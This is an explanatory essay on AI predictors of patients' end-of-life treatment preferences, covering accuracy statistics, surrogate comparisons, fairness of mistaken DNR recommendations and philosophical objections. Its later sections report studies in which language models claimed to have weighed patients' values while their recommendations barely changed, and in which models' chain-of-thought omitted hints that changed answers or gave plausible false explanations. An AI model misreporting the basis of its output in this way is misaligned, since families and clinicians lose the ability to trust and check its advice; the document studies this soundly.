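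Participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%) after reading its argument. In nine of those cases they had chosen the opposite beforehand, so ACPAgent matched their original choices in only 56 cases (74.7%). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a web page about a related project in Singapore, gives the 86.7% without mentioning this.

Even 74.7% is only slightly better than a simple rule would have achieved. Going by the decisions that Sim and colleagues list, recommending CPR for everybody in the first two scenarios and for nobody in the other three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices. ACPAgent matched only three more, despite having all the personal information that participants provided. The comparison slightly favors the rule, since one has to see the answers to know in which scenarios it should recommend CPR.

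Sim and colleagues had not expected the nine reversals, and take them as a sign that ACPAgent influenced the participants as well as learning from them. Some people may have noticed a consideration they had overlooked and made a better informed choice. Others may have deferred to a fluent argument, which is the danger in letting a model draft an advance directive for a patient to approve. A researcher could find out more by asking the same people again a week later, without showing them the argument.

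Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one stated preference between scenarios. The activities they found meaningful stayed much the same, while their goals of care and their ratings for pain and cost changed more. One woman lowered both ratings from 5 to 1 after reading about long dependence and a move to a nursing home, and called CPR a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". A system that recorded only her first ratings would have kept using them after she had changed her mind.

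### Ratings, dilemmas and reasons

P4-DT, a prototype reported in August 2026, collects ratings from patients and also presents them with dilemmas, asking them to explain their answers in their own words. In a study of 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, the model predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices correctly. The surrogates predicted 55.0% correctly on their own and 61.7% when they could see the model's output, so they must often have kept to an answer that differed from the model's.

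These percentages match 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, which would be five for each pair. If there were 60, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 89%, and the range should be wider still because each patient gave several answers. The model's lead over the surrogates is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain it, but 12 patients are too few to show how big the lead would be elsewhere.

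Adding the dilemmas and written reasons raised accuracy by 15 percentage points over ratings of values alone, or nine more correct predictions out of 60. One likely explanation is that dilemmas force people to make trade-offs that ratings let them avoid. Nearly all the Swiss couples in Meier's study said that communicating and feeding themselves were both important, but those answers don't show what anyone would give up to keep either ability.

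The weights may also change with the circumstances. The additive model gives independence the same weight whether a patient has ten years to live or two weeks. Someone might put up with a great deal to stay independent for ten years but not care who washes them in their last fortnight. NUS Medicine is designing its system to learn how the priorities of longevity, comfort, independence and burden on others shift between situations. Each weight in the formula would then be a function of the situation, and estimating it would require the patient to answer many more questions. Written reasons may reduce the number of questions needed, since a language model can apply a statement like "I wouldn't mind being washed if it were only for the end" to many cases.

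Reasons can also show what a patient means by a word. A rating of 9 out of 10 for independence would be as ambiguous as Mrs. Petrie's letter, but a sentence about her daughters having to wash her would make her meaning clear. Nolan, Balch and colleagues found something similar in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*. Their model's recommendations averaged 3.58 out of 5 for how well they reflected patients' values, and did best when the values were given as short free text.

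A less flattering explanation for the 15 points is that answers to dilemmas predict answers to other dilemmas well. Park and colleagues make a similar point about surveys, which predicted attitudes well partly because they are designed to measure them. Researchers could test whether P4-DT has learned something about patients' values by giving patients dilemmas about one kind of treatment, such as ventilators, and checking its predictions about a very different kind, such as chemotherapy.

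People can still have stable values. The participants in Singapore hardly changed their minds about which activities made life worthwhile, but they did change how much they would give up for those activities. A fixed score for each value is a poor way to record a willingness that changes.

### Whether models act on the values they receive

An accurate account of a patient's values is useless if the model mentions it but recommends the same treatment it would have without it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested for this in GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read 13 versions of two cases based on real medical notes, one about cancer and one about heart disease, for a total of 104 trials. One version of each case gave no preferences, and the other twelve added a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than its length,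 or the reverse.

The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was on a scale from 1 to 5. Basu calculated how far each rating moved from the one given when no preferences were stated, then divided by 4, the largest possible move. The averages ranged from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points on the scale. When the statements clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek's ratings always moved in the right direction, GPT's and Claude's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini's 62.5%. Yet all four models reported in every case that they had acknowledged the patient's values.

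A family reading such output would naturally assume that the patient's values had shaped the recommendation. Asking GPT-5.2 to list those values before reasoning did not help, and its average shift fell slightly. Asking it to score every treatment against the patient's values did somewhat better, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

It is hard to say how large the shifts should have been. If one treatment is clearly best for almost any patient, a good adviser will recommend it whatever the patient says about quality of life, and Basu did not compare the models with doctors. The study also covered only two cases, asked each model about each version only once, and relied on the models' own ratings of aggressiveness. Newer models may respond differently. Shifts in the wrong direction are more worrying than small shifts, because a patient who asks for gentler treatment should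 at least not be pushed toward a harsher one.

The models' recommendations also differed when no preferences were stated. GPT-5.2's averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the four models. If Mrs. Petrie's hospital switched models, the switch could change the advice to her children more than anything she had told either model about herself. Before relying on a system, developers could check for this by rerunning each patient's case with the stated values reversed and with no values stated, and showing the family how much the recommendation changed.

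## How accuracy is tested and what the scores show

Nobody can directly measure how often a proxy is right about patients like Mrs. Petrie, because they can't say what they want now, and if they recover, weeks on a ventilator may have changed their views. Earp and colleagues add that some illnesses change people so much that one might doubt whether the survivor is the same person. This problem affects every method, including asking a spouse, so researchers can only compare methods with one another.

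### Two substitutes for the true answer

Nearly all tests use imagined cases. A person with capacity says what they would want in the case, and a relative or a proxy tries to predict the answer. In an example that Shalowitz and colleagues quote, the person imagines that a major stroke has left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and that after a few months a doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake. They then say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

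Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that this method overstates relatives' accuracy, because in a real emergency they would have to absorb the medical facts while frightened and grieving. Distress would not affect a computer program, but the program would have to rely on whatever information the hospital could find at the time.

The other substitute is the before-and-after study that Earp and colleagues propose. With patients awaiting a major operation, some of whom will spend days unconscious afterwards, it might run like this:

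1. Researchers collect the data that the proxy will use.
2. Shortly before the operation, they ask each patient about treatments that might become necessary.
3. The proxy and a relative predict the answers without seeing them.
4. Patients who recover answer the same questions again.

These patients may well need the treatments, so their answers should be better evidence than those of healthy people. But a patient who has told a researcher that she would refuse a tracheostomy has in effect left instructions, and her doctors should follow them whatever the proxy predicts. The study therefore measures accuracy in people who no longer need a prediction. Nobody could have enrolled Mrs. Petrie in such a study, because her stroke came without warning.

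The answers before and after the illness may also conflict. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* describes frail older people who rated several goals over 24 weeks. Ratings for comfort, independence and three other goals were stable in at least 80% of them, but ratings for extending life were stable in only 61%. Researchers would have to specify in advance which answer the proxy should predict. Substituted judgment seems to favor the earlier one, since it was the patient's latest view when doctors had to decide.

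### How well relatives do

The figure of 68% for relatives comes from Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). They combined 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered 151 imagined cases, giving 19,526 pairs of answers. More than nine in ten cases involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either.

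*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review by Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), gives a median accuracy of 71%. Half of the results fell between 64% and 75%, but the full range was 33% to 100%. Both extremes came from one study of 14 pairs. All eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with two of the six who only heard a description.

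The two reviews disagree about whether discussion makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found that it did not, while Clayton and colleagues list five studies in which surrogates predicted better after planning or discussion. In one study of 300 pairs, a detailed conversation about end-of-life care nearly doubled the odds of a correct prediction. Perhaps the conversation has to be detailed to help. According to Meier and colleagues, such discussions mainly reduce the number of surrogates who say they don't know.

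Relatives may also choose wrongly because they rely on their own wishes. In a survey published in October 2026, nearly 6,000 US adults each read about two unconscious 85-year-olds with a sudden, severe illness, one of whom had dementia, and said whether a surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. People who would want it for themselves recommended it more often, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). Nicholas, Langa and colleagues had already found in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* that people fall back on their own preferences when the patient's wishes are unclear.

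In the new survey many respondents departed from wishes that were perfectly clear. Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, gives the share of cases in which they recommended treatment:

| Patient's advance directive | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

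If respondents had always followed the directives, the second row would be 100% and the third 0%. Responses went against the request 59% of the time when a patient with dementia had asked for treatment, but under 8% of the time when the patient had asked for comfort care.

The respondents were judging strangers, and the cases did not specify how severe the dementia was or how likely the patient was to survive, so these are not error rates for real families. Still, most of the errors were in the same direction, which an overall accuracy figure such as 68% would not show.

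### Scoring well by always saying yes

Suppose that 65 out of 100 people want resuscitation. A program that always answers "yes" scores 65% without knowing anything about anybody, and it is wrong about all 35 people who would refuse. A proxy that scores 70% has closed only a seventh of the gap between that program and perfection:

(70 − 65) / (100 − 65) = 5/35 = 1/7

If opinion had been evenly divided, the same 70% would have closed two fifths of the gap.

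The best constant answer depends on the treatment. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 74.4% of the hospital patients who took part would accept admission to intensive care, but only 46.6% would accept artificial nutrition. Always answering "yes" for intensive care would therefore be right 74% of the time, and always answering "no" for artificial nutrition would be right 53% of the time. A proxy with 70% accuracy would score about 4 percentage points below the constant answer on intensive care and about 17 points above it on artificial nutrition.

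Human surrogates can have the same problem. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of emergency-department patients and companions about a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. The companions matched the patients' answers 96% of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. The companions identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

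Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both people answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. In this case pₑ is 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, so κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

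Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer another measure, which gives 0.96. Either measure is a defensible summary of all 200 pairs, but the relevant result for someone who would refuse the drug is that companions recognized one refuser in five.

The same companions were right only 49% of the time about whether patients would join one type of clinical trial. Accuracy depends so much on the questions that comparing a proxy's score in one study with relatives' 68% in others makes little sense. The proxy and the relatives should predict the same people's answers to the same cases, as the proxy and the partners did in the Swiss study by Starke's team.

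### People who disagree with themselves

A proxy can also look worse than it is, because people do not always repeat their own answers. To allow for this, some researchers divide a system's accuracy by the rate at which people agree with themselves when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a system that reaches "85% of self-consistency" matches

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or 68% of the answers. Mixing up the two scales makes a system look much better than it is. Earp and colleagues cite an early result from the interview simulations by Park's team, which reached about 85% of participants' own consistency. They describe the measure correctly, but go on to say that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates. The surrogates' 68% is a plain match rate, and in this example it is exactly what the 85% amounts to.

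A proxy could score above 80%. Suppose each person has a settled view and reports it 89% of the time, with random slips otherwise. Two of their answers to the same yes-or-no question would agree if both were settled or both were slips, which would happen about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). A proxy that knew everyone's settled view would match 89% of their answers, more than the 80% matched by their own answers on another occasion. If a constant "yes" scores 65% and the ceiling is somewhere from 80% to 89%, a proxy that scores 70% has achieved between a fifth and a third of the possible improvement. This describes its performance more fairly than one seventh does, but the improvement is still not impressive.

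Seriously ill patients may be less consistent than this. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Some studies asked up to seven times and counted any change, so it doesn't follow that half of patients change their answer when asked a second time. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. In one study that asked only twice, over six years, fewer than a quarter changed.

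People don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how accurately a proxy can predict their choices. Because this limit varies so much, developers should ask some of their own participants the same questions twice and publish the share of answers that stayed the same alongside the proxy's accuracy. The time between the two rounds should be short enough that few people have had a reason to change their minds.

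### What twelve pairs can establish

Suppose that researchers test a proxy on 12 patient-surrogate pairs, with one decision for each patient, and it predicts nine correctly. Its score of 75% looks comfortably better than 68%. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically strays through luck, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 12) = 0.125

or 12.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from roughly 50% to 100%. This formula is crude for small samples, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 47% to 91%. The proxy could be much worse than a typical relative or much better.

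Asking each of the 12 patients five questions would produce 60 answers. If these were independent, a score of 75% would have a margin of about 11 points either way. But a proxy that misrepresents Mrs. Petrie's fear of dependence will probably get several of her answers wrong. If the 60 answers contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the margin would be 19 points. The P4-DT study also had 12 pairs, so its percentages have this kind of uncertainty.

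Researchers would need about 290 patients, with one decision each, to measure accuracy with a margin of error of five percentage points. They would need more to check the proxy separately for women, Catholics or people with dementia.

### Learning a common mistake

Even in a large study with a suitable baseline, a proxy can score well by predicting choices that rest on mistaken beliefs. In the Swiss survey of beliefs about CPR by Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), the 9.3% of people who judged the chance of survival correctly were 18 percentage points more likely than the rest to refuse CPR. The true chance is below 8%, and participants only had to pick the lowest of four ranges, 0 to 25%, to be correct.

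Overall, 65.2% wanted CPR. If the mistaken belief explains the 18-point difference, correcting it in the 90.7% of participants who held it would move about 16% of the whole sample from accepting CPR to refusing it (0.907 × 18). Support for CPR would fall to about 49%. A model that reproduced every original answer would score 100% on the usual test but be wrong about roughly one in six participants once they knew the facts.

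The survey alone can't establish that the belief is responsible, since people who know the odds may differ in other ways. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most people declined CPR after health workers explained the chances of survival. They also suspect that their question encouraged people to accept CPR, because it mentioned no alternative such as comfort care, and some people may have thought refusing meant being abandoned.

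A proxy meant to predict a patient's informed choice therefore needs to be trained and tested on answers from people who have had CPR explained to them.

Testing predictions against hospital records instead of survey answers would not solve the problem. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. A model trained to predict those orders could score very well by learning what doctors tend to write rather than what patients want.

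### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

The mistaken belief about CPR pushes predictions toward treatment, while respondents in the October survey erred mostly toward withholding it. An accuracy score counts both kinds of error equally. Here are two invented proxies, each tested on 100 people of whom 65 want CPR and 35 do not:

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Wants CPR, but the proxy predicts refusal | 5 | 25 |
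| Refuses CPR, but the proxy predicts acceptance | 25 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order tells staff not to attempt CPR. If doctors followed Proxy B, they would write DNR orders for 25 people who wanted CPR. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) argues that this is the more serious error because it can irreversibly deny someone treatment, whereas clinicians and family can still review a decision to treat. The paper recommends that developers penalize mistaken DNR recommendations more heavily during training.

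A similar adjustment is possible when someone uses the prediction. Let p be the probability that the patient would refuse, and suppose that wrongly withholding treatment is k times as bad as wrongly giving it. The expected harm of withholding is k(1 − p), and the expected harm of treating is p. Withholding is therefore better only if

p > k / (k + 1)

The probability of refusal must be above 50% when k = 1 and above 80% when k = 4. The invented population model gave Mrs. Petrie a 65% chance of refusing the tracheostomy, so if the two errors are equally bad, her doctors should withhold it. If wrongly withholding it is twice as bad as wrongly performing it (k = 2), the threshold is 67% and they should operate.

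Accuracy data cannot determine the right value of k. Unwanted treatment is also a serious harm, and a later review may come after weeks in intensive care. Someone who considers life on a breathing tube worse than death might set k below 1. Developers could ask people which mistake they would rather their doctors made, and set k from each patient's own answer instead of using one value for everyone.

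#### Where the errors gather

A proxy can also be much less accurate for one group of patients than its average suggests. If it is right about 72% of 900 majority patients and 52% of 100 minority patients, its overall accuracy is still 70%. Ahmad expects gaps like this because medical records often contain less information about the preferences of marginalized patients, so a model has less to learn from.

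Requiring the proxy to recommend DNR orders equally often for every group could produce orders for people who don't want them. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders, which Ahmad attributes partly to mistrust of medicine and partly to different views about the end of life. Equal error rates are a better goal, but a proxy could meet it while wrongly recommending DNR orders for a quarter of the people in every group who wanted CPR. Hospitals should require the rate of mistaken DNR recommendations to be low as well as similar between groups.

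Experienced surrogates share some of this concern. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 of them, of whom 21 supported the idea of predictors. A recurring worry was that predictors could be biased against minority groups or used to deny expensive care. Proxy B would save a hospital money, and its published accuracy would be no lower than Proxy A's.

People with cognitive impairment may be the largest group missing from the data. In *Older patients and intensive care*, about half of the patients could not answer questions about life-sustaining treatment, and the researchers excluded them. Some of these patients may have held different views from the rest even before they became impaired, and a test on the remaining half would not detect that difference.

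### How accurate is accurate enough?

In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues wrote that a personal predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than human surrogates to be useful. Ballantyne and Style, two of the critics Earp and colleagues answer in their 2026 article, object that this ignores the costs of data security, regulation and staff training, and the time patients would spend helping to build their model. Biller-Andorno and colleagues say that a system should be shown to outperform surrogates before doctors use it to question surrogates' judgments or settle disputes between them. Rzepiński and colleagues set the strictest standard, requiring certainty that the decision will match the patient's preferences.

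Earp and colleagues reply that certainty is too much to ask, because no surrogate could provide it and often the patient couldn't either. They also argue that a predictor no more accurate than a relative could still be useful. It might answer faster, draw on messages from the past few weeks, and relieve relatives of the feeling that everything depends on them. Incapacity affects so many patients that a small improvement could add up, and once the system exists, each use should be cheap. They accept that the case would be strongest if the predictor were substantially more accurate, and would welcome a formal cost-benefit analysis.

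The argument from scale is sound, provided that the extra errors do not all fall on the side of withholding treatment. An improvement of two percentage points would mean 20 more correct predictions in every 1,000 decisions. Earp and colleagues' suggestion that companies will develop the underlying technology anyway is less persuasive. Companies may well build general tools for simulating people without help from hospitals, but somebody would still have to pay to test them for medical use with hundreds of patients, and probably to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changed.

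Another critic, Mertes, would rather spend the money on advance directives, which Mertes considers a simpler tool. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have not persuaded enough people to complete them, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. But most of the Americans in the 2010 study who had requested limited or comfort care received it, so directives have worked better than Earp and colleagues suggest. The two approaches also compete less than Mertes implies, because the same questions can improve a proxy's predictions and produce a directive.

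Much of the dispute goes away once one asks what the hospital will do with the prediction. Suppose that a relative is right 68% of the time about a yes-or-no decision and a proxy 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They will give the same answer in about 57% of cases:

- Both right: 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.476
- Both wrong: 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096

When a daughter and the proxy agree, they are right 83% of the time (0.476 / 0.572). If she was unsure of her own judgment, their agreement would give her good reason to feel more confident, even though the proxy is hardly more accurate than she is. This supports Earp and colleagues' view that modest accuracy can be useful.

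When the proxy and the patient's surrogate disagree, the proxy is right only 52% of the time, which is too low to justify overruling the surrogate. If the proxy's accuracy were 85%, it would be right in 73% of disagreements. Biller-Andorno and colleagues are therefore justified in setting a higher standard for a system that settles disputes. The standard can be lower for a patient with no relatives or friends, because the alternative may be a decision by doctors who know nothing about the patient's wishes. Even then, the proxy should at least be more accurate than giving every patient the same answer, whichever answer is most often right.

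All these figures depend on the errors being independent. If Mrs. Petrie's daughter had supplied most of the information about her mother, the proxy would tend to repeat the daughter's mistakes, and its agreement with her would be much weaker evidence of what Mrs. Petrie would choose than the 83% figure implies.

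## Whether the proxy must decide for the patient's own reasons

A proxy could correctly predict that Mrs. Petrie would refuse the tracheostomy but rely on facts she would have thought irrelevant, such as her age and her husband's death. Some philosophers hold that a decision based on such facts does not represent the patient, even if it matches what she would have chosen. More accurate predictions would not resolve this objection, because it applies even to a proxy that is always right.

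### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

Sharadin raised an early version of the objection, aimed at population predictors, in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018). It starts from a legal puzzle in which a blue bus hits Jane's car and the only question is who owned the bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in the city, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says this one belonged to the Red Bus Company.

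If such witnesses are right 80% of the time, there is still a 96% chance that the Blue Bus Company owned the bus (0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, against 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008). The overwhelming majority of American courts would not find in Jane's favor, even though in a civil case she only has to show that her claim is more likely than not. Legal scholars mostly agree that it would not be enough even if the company owned 999 of every 1,000 buses. They think the court needs some evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness who says it was the Blue Bus Company's. Group frequencies without such support are called "naked" statistical evidence.

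If another company's bus had hit Jane, a witness would probably have said something different, but the 99% figure would have stayed the same. The invented population model has the same weakness. It gave Mrs. Petrie a 35% chance of accepting the operation because she is a widow over 70 who sometimes prays, and all of that would be true whatever she thought about operations. The letter is better evidence about her, since a woman who liked being looked after is unlikely to have written it.

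Sharadin applies the puzzle to medicine with an example, stressing that nobody recommends what happens in it. A patient's advance directive refuses palliative care (care aimed at comfort) in exactly the patient's present situation. The hospital's ethics board calculates that someone with the patient's demographic traits has a 99.94% chance of wanting it. The board concludes that the patient really does want it, and the doctors provide it.

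The patient seems to have a complaint, but it is hard to identify. The complaint can't be that the treatment is probably the wrong one, because people are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences, and a strong enough statistic would be a better guide to those preferences than the directive. If the patient wrote the directive only to get the preferred treatment, the complaint also can't be that the doctors ignored it.

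On what Sharadin calls the autonomy diagnosis, the board wronged the patient by treating a preference as if group membership had caused it, when people form and revise their preferences for reasons. On the debunking diagnosis, the board's reliance on statistics only seems wrong. Suppose a dinner guest brings wine because the host listens to National Public Radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. If the guest says only "I know you listen to NPR", the host may feel insulted, because it sounds as if her taste were merely a product of her listening habits. The insult disappears once the guest adds that this was the best available clue to what she would like. Sharadin leans toward debunking but concludes only that anyone troubled by naked statistics in court should also be troubled by them in hospitals.

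The palliative care case is persuasive largely because it includes a directive. Most people regard a directive as a decision, not just evidence of a preference, so they will feel that the doctors disobeyed the patient. Sharadin's stipulation formally rules out that complaint, but readers may still be reacting to it. Without the directive, the doctors would have only the statistic to guide them about an unconscious patient's wishes, and using it would seem much less objectionable. That situation is also much closer to the one population predictors were designed for.

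### Why a hospital might accept evidence that a court would not

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defended the population predictor against this and several other objections in 2022. They deny that it treats a patient's traits as causes. For example, being born in the Midwest might predict refusal of aggressive treatment only because more people there dislike being a burden. They also point out that developers can include individual evidence and families can add what they know, so the statistics are naked only when nobody knows anything else about the patient. They think a prediction is especially valuable, and hard to object to, when a patient has no directive, relatives or friends.

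Their most interesting argument is that many treatment decisions, unlike court cases, do not start from a presumption. A court presumes that the defendant is not liable, and the evidence has to be good enough to overturn that. But if a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia, doctors no longer presume that they must prolong the patient's life. The statistics therefore have no presumption to overturn, and there is no reason to exclude them.

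This seems right for Mrs. Petrie's tracheostomy, if her doctors regard both options as reasonable. But Jardas and colleagues mention that CPR is an exception, because doctors still attempt it by default unless they have clear reason to think the patient opposed it. CPR is also the only treatment for which the 2025 Swiss models predict patients' preferences. A doctor who wrote a do-not-resuscitate order based on the demographic model alone would be using naked statistics to overturn a presumption, as in Jane's case. The legal comparison is therefore strongest against predicting CPR preferences, the use for which researchers have the best data.

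### Facts that the patient would have thought irrelevant

A philosopher named John accepts Sharadin's point about the wine but has another worry. Suppose a woman raised in a churchgoing family thought about her religion as an adult and decided it was true. If a program uses her religion to predict what she would want in a complicated case, its prediction is based on reasoning she would recognize as her own. If it makes the same prediction from her age, which she never treats as a reason for anything, John thinks it fails to respect her autonomy fully. Her husband may be wrong more often than the program, but he at least tries to think in her terms. John does not conclude that hospitals should reject such programs, because giving patients the treatment they want is also part of respecting their autonomy.

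O'Neil's version is less demanding. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, it would be enough if the patient would not reject the information as inappropriate.

Even that is difficult for a statistical model. Suppose Mrs. Petrie would have hated being judged by her age. Deleting the −0.8 for being 70 or over raises her total from −0.6 to +0.2 and her probability of accepting from 35% to 55%, which reverses the prediction. But this treats her as a younger woman. If the developers instead refitted the model without age, the coefficient for living without a partner would probably include some of the effect of age, because widows tend to be old. Her age would still influence the prediction through a trait she had not objected to.

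Jardas and colleagues reply to John that the predictor uses a patient's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for wanting it. They add that a breathing tube happens to a patient, whereas a surrogate's reasons for choosing it are not part of the patient's life. In one example, a patient did not want her place of birth to count in decisions about her. A prediction that uses it has a 75% chance of being right, and one that leaves it out has a 55% chance. They think using it would serve her autonomy better, although it would go against a wish that also deserves some weight.

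Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, gives such wishes more importance. In Mainz's example, Adam has not spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his treatment. He falls unconscious, and she is the only relative who correctly guesses that he would refuse life support. Respecting his wish to exclude her would mean giving him treatment he would not want. Mainz sees no principled reason why the preference about treatment should always take priority, and treats John's objection as one instance of this wider problem.

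Mainz is right that some people care about how a proxy decides, and this is a reason to ask people which methods and information they would accept. It doesn't support a general rule that proxies must use the patient's own reasons. As Mainz says, the objection also applies to relatives, since a patient may dislike the way a brother makes decisions.

Jardas and colleagues argue that most people care only about the result. They imagine a game show in which a wife must guess her spouse's treatment preferences, and the couple wins a million dollars if every guess is right. Presumably the spouse would want her to use whatever method works best. But the show can check her guesses against the spouse's own answers, and a hospital can't do that for an unconscious patient. The patient's family can judge a prediction only by how well the method did with other people and by what the prediction is based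 on in this case. So the basis for a prediction matters even to a patient who cares only about getting the right treatment.

### Understanding the patient's mind

The personal predictor was partly a response to these objections, because it would work from the patient's own words. Funer and Hempeler answer that its predictions would still be inferences from correlations, however much personal data it used. Starke and Jox also think that personal data is not enough. In their view, respecting someone's autonomy means understanding that person's reasoning and applying it, and people gain this understanding by having a relationship with the patient and knowing the patient's story. A prediction made without this understanding could be accurate "by pure chance".

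A system can predict one patient's choice correctly by chance. A good record over hundreds of patients rules out chance, but it doesn't establish that the system understood any of them. The 2007 rule matched patients' answers as often as their relatives did, even though it contained no information about any individual patient.

According to Earp and colleagues, Gligorov and Randall (2024) argue that a good prediction requires a model of the patient's mind that includes the patient's beliefs, desires and fears about medicine and how these relate to one another. The relations matter because a proxy could not tell from a list of Mrs. Petrie's fears and hopes whether she saw her hatred of dependence as part of the pride she wanted to lose.

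Earp and colleagues doubt that a proxy must understand the patient's reasons. If a grandfather would not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps his family to know this even if they don't know why. The 2024 proposal raises a related concern about double standards, since few people would accuse a relative of failing to respect the patient for correctly reporting what the patient said in a recent conversation without knowing the reason for it. Many patients cannot explain their own preferences when a doctor asks. Relatives also predict patients' preferences less well than one would expect if shared life gave them as much insight as Starke and Jox suppose.

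The last point is a good one. The examples of the grandfather and the relative are less convincing, because in both the patient presumably stated the preference and had already weighed the reasons, so nobody else needed to. When a system infers a preference that the patient never expressed, nobody may have weighed the reasons.

Earp and colleagues also compare the predictor with medical treatments, since doctors often know that a drug works without knowing why. But doctors know that it works because they have seen what happened to patients who took it. Starke and Jox observe that a wrong diagnosis can come to light later, while no such check is feasible for decisions at the end of life.

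### Whether a stated reason is the real one

Earp and colleagues also reply that a language model can produce reasons for its prediction, which people can then evaluate. Their example is the man's June 1990 email about his friend's father. They add that such an email would be relevant but not decisive, and that someone would have to consider it alongside everything else known about him.

This reply works best if the stated reason is what led to the prediction. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the causes of the output, a definition taken from research on interpreting AI systems. Many language models now write a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People naturally read these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer.

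Researchers can test this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors one of the answers. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, a faithful explanation should presumably mention the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and six types of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The first two rows below show results from Chen and colleagues (2025), as reported by Young.

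| Models and hints | How often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested in 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, tested in 2025 | 39% |
| Lowest of Young's 12 models | 39.7% |
| Highest of Young's 12 models | 89.9% |
| Young's 12 models, hints that appeal to someone's opinion | 53.9% |

The last row matters most for a hospital. Suppose Mrs. Petrie's son types, "Mum would never want this, would she?" and his wording changes the prediction from acceptance to refusal. If models behaved as they did in Young's tests, their reasoning would omit his remark in nearly half of such cases. It might cite the letter instead, and he would take this as independent support for what he already believed.

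He would be even less likely to find out if he saw only the final answer. Young found keywords acknowledging a hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. A hospital using such a system should therefore keep the full reasoning and let the family read it.

These percentages are not very precise, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The questions were also academic and had correct answers, and newer models may do better.

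Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an overview, cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that a model may omit the hint only because it has too little room to write everything down. An incomplete explanation is better than a false one, but if the system left out the one thing that changed its prediction, the reason for the omission would matter little to Mrs. Petrie's children.

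There is also evidence that models give false explanations for their answers. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models have changed their answers when researchers reordered the options, then given logical-sounding arguments that hid the real cause. Similarly, in Basu's medical study, every model reported taking the patient's values into account, even when its recommendation barely changed.

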